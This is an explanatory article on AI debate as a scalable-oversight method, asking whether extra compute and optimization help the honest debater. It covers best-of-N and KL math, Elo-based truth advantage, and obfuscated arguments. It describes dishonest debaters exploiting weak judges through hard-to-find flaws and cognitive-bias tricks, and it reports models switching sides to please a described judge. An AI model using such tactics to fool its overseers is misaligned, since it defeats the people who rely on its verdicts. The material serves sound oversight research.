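# Does giving AI debaters more optimization and compute help the honest side?

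## How AI debate works and how help to the honest side is measured

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their human overseers cannot settle alone. Two models, usually language models, argue against each other, and a judge who is weaker or knows less than they do picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train models. The debaters learn from the judge's verdicts, and the hope is that being right is the most reliable way to win. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervision that keeps working when the system becomes more capable than its supervisor.

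More skill or computing power can help a debater find better evidence for a true answer, but it can also help a debater build a better case for a false one. Stronger models will make the judge's verdicts more reliable if the honest debater gains more, but debate will get worse as the need for it grows if the dishonest debater gains more. Researchers have tested this with different games, ways of strengthening the debaters and measures of success, so the results need to be read with those differences in mind.

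### One question, two answers and a judge

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers "Alaska" and the other, Bob, answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then says that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them makes a statement that the judge can assess correctly and the other cannot overturn. Only one debater can win, so raising one's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

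A debate follows one line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones, so the judge never considers everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where the best move depends on every possible continuation, yet an amateur who watches two professionals finish a single game gets decent evidence about which of them is better. The comparison holds only if both players are strong. If Alice had not thought of the passport, the judge would have chosen Bali. Lying must also be harder than refuting a lie.

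In the original game both debaters choose their own answers, but many experiments with language models assign the answers instead. A 2023 progress update from Anthropic described debates on questions with two possible answers, one assigned to each debater. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same setup. Its debates run for three rounds. In each round both debaters read what came before and write their next arguments at the same time, in at most 150 words each. After the last round, the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Model judges tend to favour the side in a certain position, so they judged every debate twice, with the order swapped. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used most of this design and also tried sequential turns, where the second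 speaker sees the first speaker's argument and gets the last word.

When experimenters assign the answers, one debater is always wrong, and they know which. The "honest side" is the debater whose answer is correct, regardless of what the model believes or intends. The same model argues the honest side in one debate and the dishonest side in the next, often against a copy of itself.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions, but no opponent argues for the other answer. Khan and colleagues had the consultant argue for the correct answer in half of the runs and the incorrect one in the other half, so a judge that always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time. Kenton and colleagues did the same in 2024, and describe this as imitating a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which the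 human cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

That is a weak baseline for debate. Models that choose their own answers mostly pick the right one (on 71% to 88% of questions in the 2024 study, depending on the type of task). In "open consultancy", the consultant therefore argues for the answer it would have given anyway. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use this as their main baseline in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, reasoning that forcing consultants to argue for false answers can make consultancy look artificially weak.

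### When the solver chooses its own answer

Many tasks do not come with two answers to choose from, so researchers use a solver to produce an answer and a critic to attack it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the solver writes out a solution to a mathematics problem, the critic argues against it, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. A longer version gives the solver a rebuttal before the verdict. The experimenters sample the judge eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

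The critic in that game gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, even when the solution is right. Elasky and colleagues instead let the critic agree or disagree with the solver, so both can win or both can lose. In "open debate", an intermediate form that Kenton and colleagues introduced in 2024, one debater defends the answer it would give if asked directly, and the other automatically takes the opposite answer.

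With free choice, the honest side is the solver if its answer is right and the critic if it is wrong. Free choice also changes the purpose of the debate. According to the blog post that accompanied the 2026 paper, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the developers keep only the solver's first answer at deployment and discard the rest. The critic and the rebuttal are there to make the training signal more accurate. On this view, it matters little whether the critic is fair, as long as the solver's answers improve.

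### What the judge lacks

A judge can be weaker than the debaters in two different ways. One is an information gap, where the debaters can read something that the judge cannot. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and showed the judge only the question, the two answers and the arguments. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool checked whether each quotation appeared in it. The experimenters told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues concede that this verification matters a great deal, because without it the dishonest side could invent a different plot and the judge could not find out.

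OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary of the original proposal for a general audience, describes an even simpler version. The judge is an image classifier that has to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The debaters see the whole image and take turns revealing pixels, one trying to lead the judge to the right digit and the other to a wrong one. They can mislead the judge through their choice of pixels, but they cannot change what a pixel shows.

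Under a reasoning gap, the judge sees the whole problem but is worse at solving it than the debater. Elasky and colleagues used programming-contest problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on coloured grids. In one of their pairings, the debating model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solves 62.5% of the puzzles on its own, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solves 12.5%. The gap can also develop during an experiment. In the 2026 mathematics study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge model solves about 66% of the problems itself. The solver starts slightly below that but overtakes the judge once training begins.

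The baseline that a debate has to beat depends on the kind of gap between the judge and the debaters. A judge who has not read the story can do little more than guess, so almost any relevant quotation helps. Elasky and colleagues suspect that some of the gains in such experiments come from delivering evidence and have little to do with checking an argument. A judge who has the full problem can try to solve it alone, and a debate has to improve on that attempt. Success across an information gap is therefore weaker evidence about whether debate would help when AI systems reason better than their overseers.

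### Ways of making a debater stronger

Researchers can swap in a better base model. This is easy to do, but the results are hard to interpret because a better model differs in knowledge, reasoning and style all at once, and a particular judge may favor one style. Kenton and colleagues noticed in 2024 that judges from Google's Gemini family rated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 lower than its general abilities would suggest, and they suspected that the judges favored text from other Gemini models.

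Researchers can also give the same model more rounds, which let it answer its opponent, or more reasoning tokens, which let it think in private before it speaks. Private reasoning can affect a debater's credibility. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* switched it off to save money, and critics then often raised several supposed flaws and retracted them one by one before settling on a real one. By then, a judge had reason to distrust them. Letting debaters write more also has a drawback, because model judges tend to prefer longer arguments. Khan and colleagues therefore limited the number of words, and the 2026 mathematics study penalised critiques above a set length of 50 to 150 words.

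In critique and refinement, a second model writes N criticisms of a draft argument, a scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater uses it to revise the draft.

Best-of-N is simpler and more common. The debater writes N separate arguments, and a scoring model keeps the one it rates most likely to win. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the scoring model, which, like the judge, could not see the story. Kenton and colleagues, in 2024, set N at 4 and had the debater's own model choose the most persuasive argument. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, built a complete tree for every question, with 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This takes about 52,500 calls to the debating model and costs about $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it lets the group vary the optimization pressure on the solver and the critic independently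 without generating anything new.

To illustrate the effect of selection, suppose a debater with the correct answer produces a strong argument in 10% of its attempts, and a debater with the incorrect answer does so in 1%. The scoring model always identifies a strong argument. If only one side has a strong argument, that side wins. Otherwise, the judge picks the winner at random.

| N, for both sides | Honest side has a strong argument | Dishonest side has one | Honest side wins | Divergence (nats) |
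|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 54.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 34% | 4% | 65% | 0.6 |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 83% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 76% | 3.2 |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 92% | 54% | 4.5 |

The chance of at least one strong argument in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance in a single attempt. The honest side pulls ahead over the first 16 attempts, by which point it has about an 81% chance of having a strong argument, compared with about 15% for the dishonest side. With more attempts, the dishonest side catches up because it has more room to improve. An experimenter who stopped at 16 attempts would conclude that optimization favours the truth, while one who compared 16 with 256 would conclude that it favours the dishonest side. Real judges are not this simple, but the example shows why it is risky to extend a trend beyond the measured range.

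### How hard best-of-N pushes, and why training can push harder

The last column of the table gives the usual measure of optimization pressure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the debater after selection and the original model. If the original model writes argument y with probability p(y), and selection produces y with probability q(y), the divergence in nats is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over the selected arguments.

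For best-of-N, the standard formula for the KL divergence from the original model is ln N − (N − 1)/N. If u is an argument's rank by score, scaled so that the original model's arguments are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest of N ranks has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)), which is ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln u. For the highest rank, the average of ln u is −1/N, which gives the formula. At N = 16 the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, so a selected argument is, on a geometric average, about six times as probable as it was before selection.

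Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far lower. In their example, a model has only two equally likely outputs, so its divergence can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.7 nats), but the formula keeps growing with N. The formula is close enough for long arguments, where the same text rarely appears twice. They also proved that the best of N samples beats a single sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 94% at N = 16. Those wins are based on the scoring model's ranking, and a judge with other preferences may well award fewer.

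In best-of-N sampling, raising N soon adds little optimization because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reached about 6 nats with 1,000 samples and about 10 with 60,000. By the same formula, 20 nats would take more than a billion samples.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the judge's verdict serves as the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the debater to make successful arguments more likely. Each round starts from the model adjusted in the previous round, so the changes accumulate. Gao and colleagues found that the model's divergence from the original then grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, unless the experimenter adds a penalty for it. Training can therefore produce arguments that the original model would almost never have written. The debater can also learn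 a trick that works on the judge for every question. Arcadia Alignment points out that best-of-N cannot show how such a trick would spread, because it selects arguments separately for each question.

However, Gao and colleagues advise against using divergence, measured in nats, to compare different methods, because they found that reinforcement learning needs far more of it than best-of-N for the same improvement. Divergence remains the standard measure within one method. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) conclude that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, up to a ceiling set by how much preference data went into the scoring model. Past that point, further optimization brings no gain and may do harm.

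Gao and colleagues measured the harm by optimizing against one scoring model and checking the results with a larger one that they treated as the truth. The true score under best-of-N followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. As d increases, the score rises, peaks and then falls. They studied single answers rather than debates, but a judge who decides debates is also an imperfect scoring model. A debater that is optimized hard enough can start winning through the judge's errors and biases, which is called judge exploitation. An opponent who points out the errors might delay or prevent this, but the opponent might also exploit the judge.

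### From persuasiveness to truth

The win rate is how often the judge sides with a given debater. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have each pair of debaters swap answers, then average the results. Calculating a win rate doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it can be used for training on questions that nobody can yet answer, but it also doesn't measure whether the judge chose correctly.

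An Elo rating, as used in chess, summarizes the win rates from many pairings as one number per debater. If two debaters have ratings E1 and E2, the first should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400)). A 400-point lead means a 91% chance of winning (odds of 10 to 1), and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary.

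To measure whether a model is more persuasive when it argues for the truth, experimenters who have the answer key rate it as two players, one arguing for correct answers and the other for incorrect ones. The truth advantage is the first rating minus the second. Suppose a model has ratings of 150 and 50, and best-of-N raises them to 300 and 100. The model becomes more persuasive on both sides, and its truth advantage doubles from 100 to 200. In debates between two copies of it, the honest side's expected win rate rises from 64% to 76%. If the ratings had risen to 250 and 200 instead, the model would still have become more persuasive on both sides, but its truth advantage would have fallen to 50 and the honest side's expected win rate to 57%.

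Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer. When copies of one model debate with assigned answers, the judge is right exactly when the honest side wins, so the 64%, 76% and 57% are also forecasts of judge accuracy. In consultancy, judge accuracy can fall even when the consultant arguing for the correct answer wins more often. If a judge accepts 90% of the correct consultant's cases and 60% of the incorrect consultant's, the judge is right in 90% of the first group and 40% of the second, which averages to 65%. If more persuasive consultants raise the acceptance rates to 95% and 80%, judge accuracy drops to 57.5%.

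Solver accuracy is how often the solver's own answer is correct, regardless of the judge's verdict. It is meaningful only when the solver chooses its answer, because training cannot improve an answer the experimenter assigned. Solver accuracy can move in the opposite direction from judge accuracy.

In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, the solver gets 60 right before training. The judge accepts 54 of those and rejects 32 of the 40 wrong answers, so it is correct 86 times out of 100. After training, the solver gets 80 right, but the critic has learned to attack every answer harshly, and the judge now accepts only 40 of the 80 right answers while rejecting 19 of the 20 wrong ones. Judge accuracy has fallen from 86% to 59%, and solver accuracy has risen from 60% to 80%. From these same results, one study could report that debate failed because judge accuracy fell, and another could report that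 it succeeded because solver accuracy rose.

The solver can improve under such a judge because the judge accepts 50% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so right answers are still rewarded more often. Arcadia Alignment argues that the judge only has to be informative on average, just as an imperfect scoring model can still improve a model in ordinary training. The type of error also matters. Elasky and colleagues observe that accepting a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. However good the solver has become, a judge that is right 59% of the time is still a bad judge for someone who wants to rely on its verdicts.

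Plain judge accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. If a solver gets 10 problems out of 100 right, a judge that rejects every answer scores 90%. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two. The judge that rejects every answer gets about 0.47 out of 1. The 2026 mathematics study uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the example with the harsh critic, the coefficient falls from 0.71 to 0.37.

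## What theory predicts when both debaters get more compute

The case for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues made central to their 2018 proposal. They added that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting. If it does, a liar will lose to an equally strong honest opponent, and extra compute should help the honest side because it brings both debaters closer to perfect play. The claim could hold for some questions and fail for others. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) introduced a mathematical framework for studying when it holds.

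### What perfect play assumes

Irving and colleagues draw most of their support from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. If this judge only checks a proposed solution, with no opponent to attack it, it can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If two debaters argue in front of it for a polynomial number of steps and both play perfectly, it can handle PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nearly all computer scientists believe it is much larger.

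Their example of counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle such a large question. Suppose the debate is about how many primes there are below 2^200. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half and gives a count for each part, Bob again picks a part where she is lying, and they repeat this until a single number remains, after about 200 rounds. The judge tests whether that number is prime. The question covers about 10^60 numbers, but the judge has only had to do some addition and one primality test. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob cannot win.

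Bob has a much harder job than the judge, because he has to know the real count in each half to tell which of Alice's counts is false. With the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite, finding those counts takes roughly 2^100 steps, or 10^30. If Bob could only guess, Alice could put her whole lie in one half, and he would have an even chance of picking the other half, where all her answers are true. His chance of following the lie through all 200 rounds would be 1 in 2^200.

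The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power and only the judge is limited. It therefore doesn't establish what happens as limited budgets grow, including whether doubling both budgets helps the honest side or the dishonest one. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system can play perfectly. They hope that nearly perfect debaters would also be honest, but say this is far from a solid argument. They also require the debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger liar might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Self-play meets that condition, but Bob's problem with the primes remains even if Alice is no stronger than he is.

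### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that human debaters had run into the same problem in ordinary language. They wanted to test whether the 2018 game works when people argue about physics problems. They chose judges from online workers who passed a short critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges could follow an argument but not solve the problem themselves.

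The dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters dodged questions about the weak parts of their case, so the researchers had each side list its claims and moved the debate into one disputed claim at a time. Others used a word vaguely and decided later what they had meant, so the new rules let the opponent question that debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. The changes did not stop dishonest debaters from giving a long argument in which almost every step was true and neither side could locate the false one. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, they could construct one for every physics question they had studied, and they found no reliable way to tell it apart from an honest argument.

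In an example from formal logic, a dishonest debater has to defend a false statement, F. It picks another statement, A, that neither debater can settle and that both consider 50% likely. It then claims that A is true and that A implies F, which together would prove F. Because F is false, exactly one of these claims must be false. If A is true, then A does not imply F. If A is false, the first claim is false, but the second is true, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything.

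The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false, but can only guess which. Suppose it challenges the claim that A is true. The dishonest debater picks a new uncertain statement, B, and defends A with two claims: that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. If A is true, both are true, and the honest debater is searching a part of the argument that contains no mistake. With two levels there are four claims, each equally likely to be the false one. With ten levels there are 1,024, one of which is false.

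The dishonest debater doesn't have to write out all 1,024 claims. It needs only two new claims for each level the debate reaches, or 20 claims for ten levels. If the honest debater cannot settle statements like A and B directly, it has to search the bottom level for the flaw. Each extra level doubles that search but requires only two more claims from the dishonest debater. Equal compute budgets don't remove this advantage, and doubling both can increase it, because the dishonest debater can add many more levels while the honest one can search only one more.

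In the physics debates, the equivalent move was to pick a supporting claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and had about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong. The claim also had to sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this enough times, the debater was either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support its answer easily.

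Telling judges to distrust long arguments would also hurt honest debaters, whose arguments are often long. An expert who has solved many similar physics problems may see the answer to a new one at once but still need dozens of steps to justify it to a layperson. When Barnes and Christiano began to write out honest arguments, they reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument done, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent can also attack a sound argument by claiming that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Spot checks help little, because a judge that checks 20 of 1,024 steps has about a 2% chance of finding the one that is false.

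Barnes and Christiano also describe a case where they think the honest side would win. A dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has no prime factors because there are none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater can run a quick test that proves the number has factors, but to say reliably which claim is false, it would have to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. But it can explain to the judge that finding the factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the test. This gives the judge a reason to excuse the honest debater for not finding the flaw, and no similar reason to excuse its opponent. The honest side may well lose when it has no such explanation, for example because its confidence comes from patterns it has seen in thousands of earlier cases.

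They conclude that if the honest debater's compute is limited, debate can settle only problems in the class MA, where one side can write out a full proof and a judge can check it quickly with the help of some random choices. They had hoped debate could settle problems in PSPACE, a broader class. More compute still lets debaters check longer arguments, but it no longer gives the judge access to arguments exponentially longer than any the debaters could check. If there is enough compute to check every step, both sides can write out their full arguments and have a model trained to imitate a human judge read them.

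The trials did not show how often this happens in practice. Barnes and Christiano showed that people can construct obfuscated arguments, but they did not measure how much these arguments raise a liar's win rate or systematically ask other experts to look for the flaws. The advantage a liar gained from these arguments was less clear in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater already had many other ways to confuse the judge. Theorists have since designed protocols to limit the computation that the honest side needs, including doubly-efficient debate and prover–estimator debate.

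### Relative returns and relative cost

When both debaters have a compute budget, "harder to lie" can mean two things, and one can be true while the other is false. It can mean that a liar needs more compute than an honest debater to be equally convincing, or that a liar gains less from each increase in compute.

To separate them, let H(c) be the Elo rating of a model that argues the honest side with c units of compute, and let D(c) be the rating of the same model on the dishonest side. The judge stays the same throughout. If both sides have the same budget, the Elo formula gives the judge's accuracy as

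1 / (1 + 10^((D(c) − H(c))/400)).

Accuracy rises with compute only if the honest debater's rating, H, grows faster than the dishonest debater's rating, D. If both ratings grow at the same rate, accuracy does not change, however persuasive the debaters become.

In an invented example, the honest debater's rating with c units of compute is H = 150 + 40 log2 c and the dishonest debater's is D = 30 log2 c, so each doubling of compute adds 40 points to the honest rating and 30 to the dishonest one. With one unit each, the honest side leads by 150 points and the judge is right 70% of the time. With 16 units each, the lead is 190 points and accuracy is 75%. The dishonest side would need five doublings, or 32 units, to reach 150, the rating of an honest debater with one unit.

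If the two slopes are swapped, the dishonest side gains 40 points per doubling and the honest side gains 30. Accuracy then falls from 70% to 65% at 16 units each, and an experimenter could correctly report that extra compute favours the dishonest side. But the honest side stays ahead until each side has 2^15 (32,768) units, and the dishonest side still needs more than 13 units to match an honest side with one.

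The table adds a third invented case, in which both sides gain far more from compute but the gap between them grows just as it did in the first.

| Points per doubling, honest / dishonest | Accuracy at 1 unit each | Accuracy at 16 units each | Dishonest units needed to match 1 honest unit | Dishonest units needed to match 16 honest units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 30 | 70% | 75% | 32 | about 1,290 |
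| 30 / 40 | 70% | 65% | 13 | about 108 |
| 110 / 100 | 70% | 75% | 2.8 | about 60 |

Experiments with equal budgets can't distinguish the 40/30 case from the 110/100 case, because accuracy is the same in both at every budget. But a liar needs 32 times the compute of an honest debater with one unit in the 40/30 case, and less than three times in the 110/100 case. The 110/100 case also looks better than the 30/40 case in an equal-budget test, although lying takes much less compute in the 110/100 case.

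Equal-budget tests therefore measure relative returns, meaning which side gains more from the next doubling of compute. To measure how much compute one side needs to match the other, an experimenter has to give them different budgets, for instance by keeping the honest debater at one unit and raising the dishonest debater's budget until each wins half of the debates. Repeating this with a larger honest budget shows whether the ratio of the dishonest budget to the honest one grows. In the 40/30 case, the ratio rises from 32 when the honest debater has one unit to about 81 when it has 16. In the 30/40 case, it falls from about 13 to 7 over the same range.

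The straight lines are a simplification, since real ratings can level off, as in the earlier best-of-N example, where the honest side soon stopped improving. An obfuscated argument would also break the pattern. D would jump at the budget where a debater first manages to construct one, and H might not catch up at any feasible budget. Extrapolating from smaller budgets would not predict this.

### Errors that judges share

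The 110/100 case shows what might happen if both sides were equally good at exploiting the judge. Suppose the debaters start from the 40/30 case and learn tricks that work on this judge whether or not the answer is true, adding 70 points per doubling to each side. Accuracy at equal budgets stays the same, but the dishonest debater needs much less extra compute to match the honest one.

Human judges respond to tricks of this kind. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias in the reader, for instance by adding jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early claim to anchor the reader's judgment. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Across 369 participants,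 the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is worth about 60 Elo points in an otherwise even debate. None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect when tested alone.

The result probably overstates how well such tricks would work in a real debate. Liu and colleagues left the other side's arguments unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the jargon or the fallacy. They also kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models. The experiment shows that the judges have a weakness, but not how often the tricks would still succeed against an opponent trained to expose them.

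Irving and colleagues expected strong debaters to target the judge's existing beliefs. They thought this would help if reducing a judge's bias is easier than amplifying it, and hurt otherwise. In a small illustration using handwritten digits, they chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations against the actual judge, which comes close to perfect play. With six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the games. The judge's mistakes on randomly chosen pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The likely reason is that more search let dishonest debaters exploit a gap in the rules. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest debater could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

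Random mistakes by a judge tend to average out over many debates, but systematic ones do not. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) left open whether debate can still verify a computation if the judge is wrong on a random subset of questions. In later comments, Irving describes debate as a shortcut through a reasoning process that involves many human judgments and is too large to carry out in full. The shortcut can fail, as it does with obfuscated arguments. The full process can also give the wrong answer because the humans are systematically biased, in which case even a perfect shortcut gives the wrong answer. A 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, discusses changes to the protocol that might partly compensate for this bias. It notes that systematic human error is also a weak point in the institute's own outline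 of a safety argument for debate, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues.

The newest theoretical work on this is *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026). According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), systematic errors by the judge can let dishonest debaters win. A jury might reduce the risk, but only if its members make different mistakes. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 71% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is still right only 60% of the time, and an argument that fools one judge fools all seven.

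Carro and colleagues tested juries of language models, using prompts to give some judges a false belief about the topic. When the judges were copies of one model and most of them shared the false belief, majority voting preserved the error and larger panels did not help. Discussion among the judges did not favour the truth either. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time, but switched from an incorrect answer to the correct one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. This supports the case for diverse juries, although it is unclear from this experiment whether the different models or the different personas were responsible for the improvement. The debaters had not been optimized against these judges, so the test was milder than the attack that Voudouris and colleagues consider.

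### What judging costs, and what debaters have to learn

Even a judge without biases has limited time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. For any function that a circuit with s logic gates can compute, this number is at most log s + 3, or about 33 bits for a circuit with a billion gates. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number grows only logarithmically with the size of the question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) similarly treats human judgment as a source of yes-or-no answers that a good protocol should consult as rarely as possible.

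These results cover the judge's effort but not the debaters' compute. The prime-counting game takes very little effort to judge, but Bob still needs 10^30 steps to play it. Easy judging is of little use if the honest side lacks the compute to produce the argument it needs to win.

Debaters also have to learn what convinces the judge, which theories of perfect play assume they already know. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that training might go in circles. Both debaters would learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encountered any. One would then start lying again and win for a while. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) model this learning problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In each round, a new question arrives, one debater proposes an answer, both argue about it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters do not know the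 judge's rule in advance, never see the correct answers, and get only the verdicts as feedback.

In this setting, debaters may be unable to find a winning strategy for the truth even when one exists. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that two opponents can never learn to solve, but that two cooperating debaters learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments that lead the judge to the correct answer, while opponents choose arguments to win. More compute would not help the opponents with these problems, because they lack information.

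Misjudged debates do even more damage. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, 50 wrong labels lead to about 50 extra mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. Lechner and colleagues prove that learning through debate can be far more sensitive to errors. For any fixed number d greater than 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. If d is 20, 50 wrong verdicts can cause on the order of 1,000 mistakes. These are worst cases built for the proof, but the bound applies to every learner, however much compute it has.

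## Experiments comparing arguments for and against what is true or believed

The honest side may be ahead even before the debaters get more compute. A false answer may be hard to defend, the judge may already lean towards the right answer, or the model may argue badly for things it does not believe. Extra compute would not affect all of these causes in the same way.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

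A debater that argues for a wrong answer is not lying in the usual sense if it believes that answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied belief separately from truth in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should stay on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

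To measure beliefs, the researchers asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped those where any of the four models changed its answer, which left 145. "Belief" here means a stance a model keeps repeating, and the researchers call this a relatively weak test.

Before each sequential debate, one model read a description of the judge and then chose its side. The researchers had written the description to clash with the model's belief. For a model that ranked duty above retribution, they described a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. The real judge had no such persona and was only instructed to be objective. All four models often switched to the side that the described judge would prefer, but they rarely switched without a description. A debater's choice of side therefore doesn't reliably show what it believes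 once it has been told about the judge.

In simultaneous debates, every pair of models argued both sides of every question. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed than when they argued against it, and the same pattern appeared in sequential debates and in consultancy. Carro and colleagues chart the gap between the two ratings for each model but do not give an average. More persuasive models did not consistently have smaller gaps. In the sequential debates, o3 had by far the highest overall rating (108) and Gemini 2.0 Flash one of the lowest (−54), yet both had fairly small gaps. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly matched o3 when each argued for its own beliefs, but fell well behind when arguing against them. The sequential format also favored the second speaker, who won significantly more often in five of the six pairings.

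The judge's own views may explain much of the belief gap. On a typical question, the judge picked the same side in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shares the debaters' moral views, a debater that argues for its belief is also arguing for what the judge already thinks. The experiment did not measure the judge's beliefs, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from better arguments and how much from the judge's prior agreement.

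Their other measure makes the friendlier judge a more plausible explanation. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for its belief and one against. It rated the arguments *against* belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. They were also slightly more aggressive. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they doubt how far the comparison applies to language models. In any case, the debaters do not seem to have put less work into the side they disbelieved.

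None of this measures whether debate favours the truth, because a model can believe something false. Suppose two copies of a model believe the right answer on 80 of 100 questions, and the copy arguing for what they both believe wins 64% of the time. The judge will be right on about 58 questions. If the copies believe the right answer on only 40 questions, the same win rate leaves the judge right on about 47, which is worse than chance.

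*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) separated belief from truth in one experiment on one-sided persuasion, although the persuaders were people. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, and some then had to persuade another participant of an answer the researchers had picked at random. The table shows how often they succeeded in the final conversation, where the listener always disagreed at the start.

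| | Assigned answer was true | Assigned answer was false |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader had chosen it earlier | 56% | 43% |
| Persuader had rejected it earlier | 74% | 26% |

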